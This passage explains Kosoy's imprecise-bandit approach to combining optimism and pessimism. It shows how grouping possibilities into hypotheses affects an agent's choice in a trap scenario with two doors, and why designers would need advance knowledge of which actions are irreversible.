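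Kosoy's work on imprecise bandits combines optimism and pessimism without a mentor. A hypothesis there can give each action a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one. Under each hypothesis, the agent rates an action by the worst distribution in its set. It then acts on the hypothesis whose best action has the highest rating.

No action in a bandit has lasting consequences, so guarantees for bandits don't cover traps. But the same rule can be applied to the room with the two doors, where its choice depends on how the designer groups the possibilities. If "the left door is good" and "the right door is good" are separate hypotheses, the agent goes through a door, as other optimistic agents do. If the designer combines them into a single hypothesis that one of the doors is good, without specifying which, the worst case for each door is 0, and the agent stays with the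 button.

Combining possibilities into one hypothesis removes the agent's reason to find out which of them is true. If a single hypothesis covers both a reward of 0.8 and a reward of 0.95 for the second button, the agent judges the button by its worst case, 0.8, and never tries it. The designer would therefore have to separate possibilities that the agent can test safely and combine those that it can't, which requires knowing in advance which actions might be irreversible.
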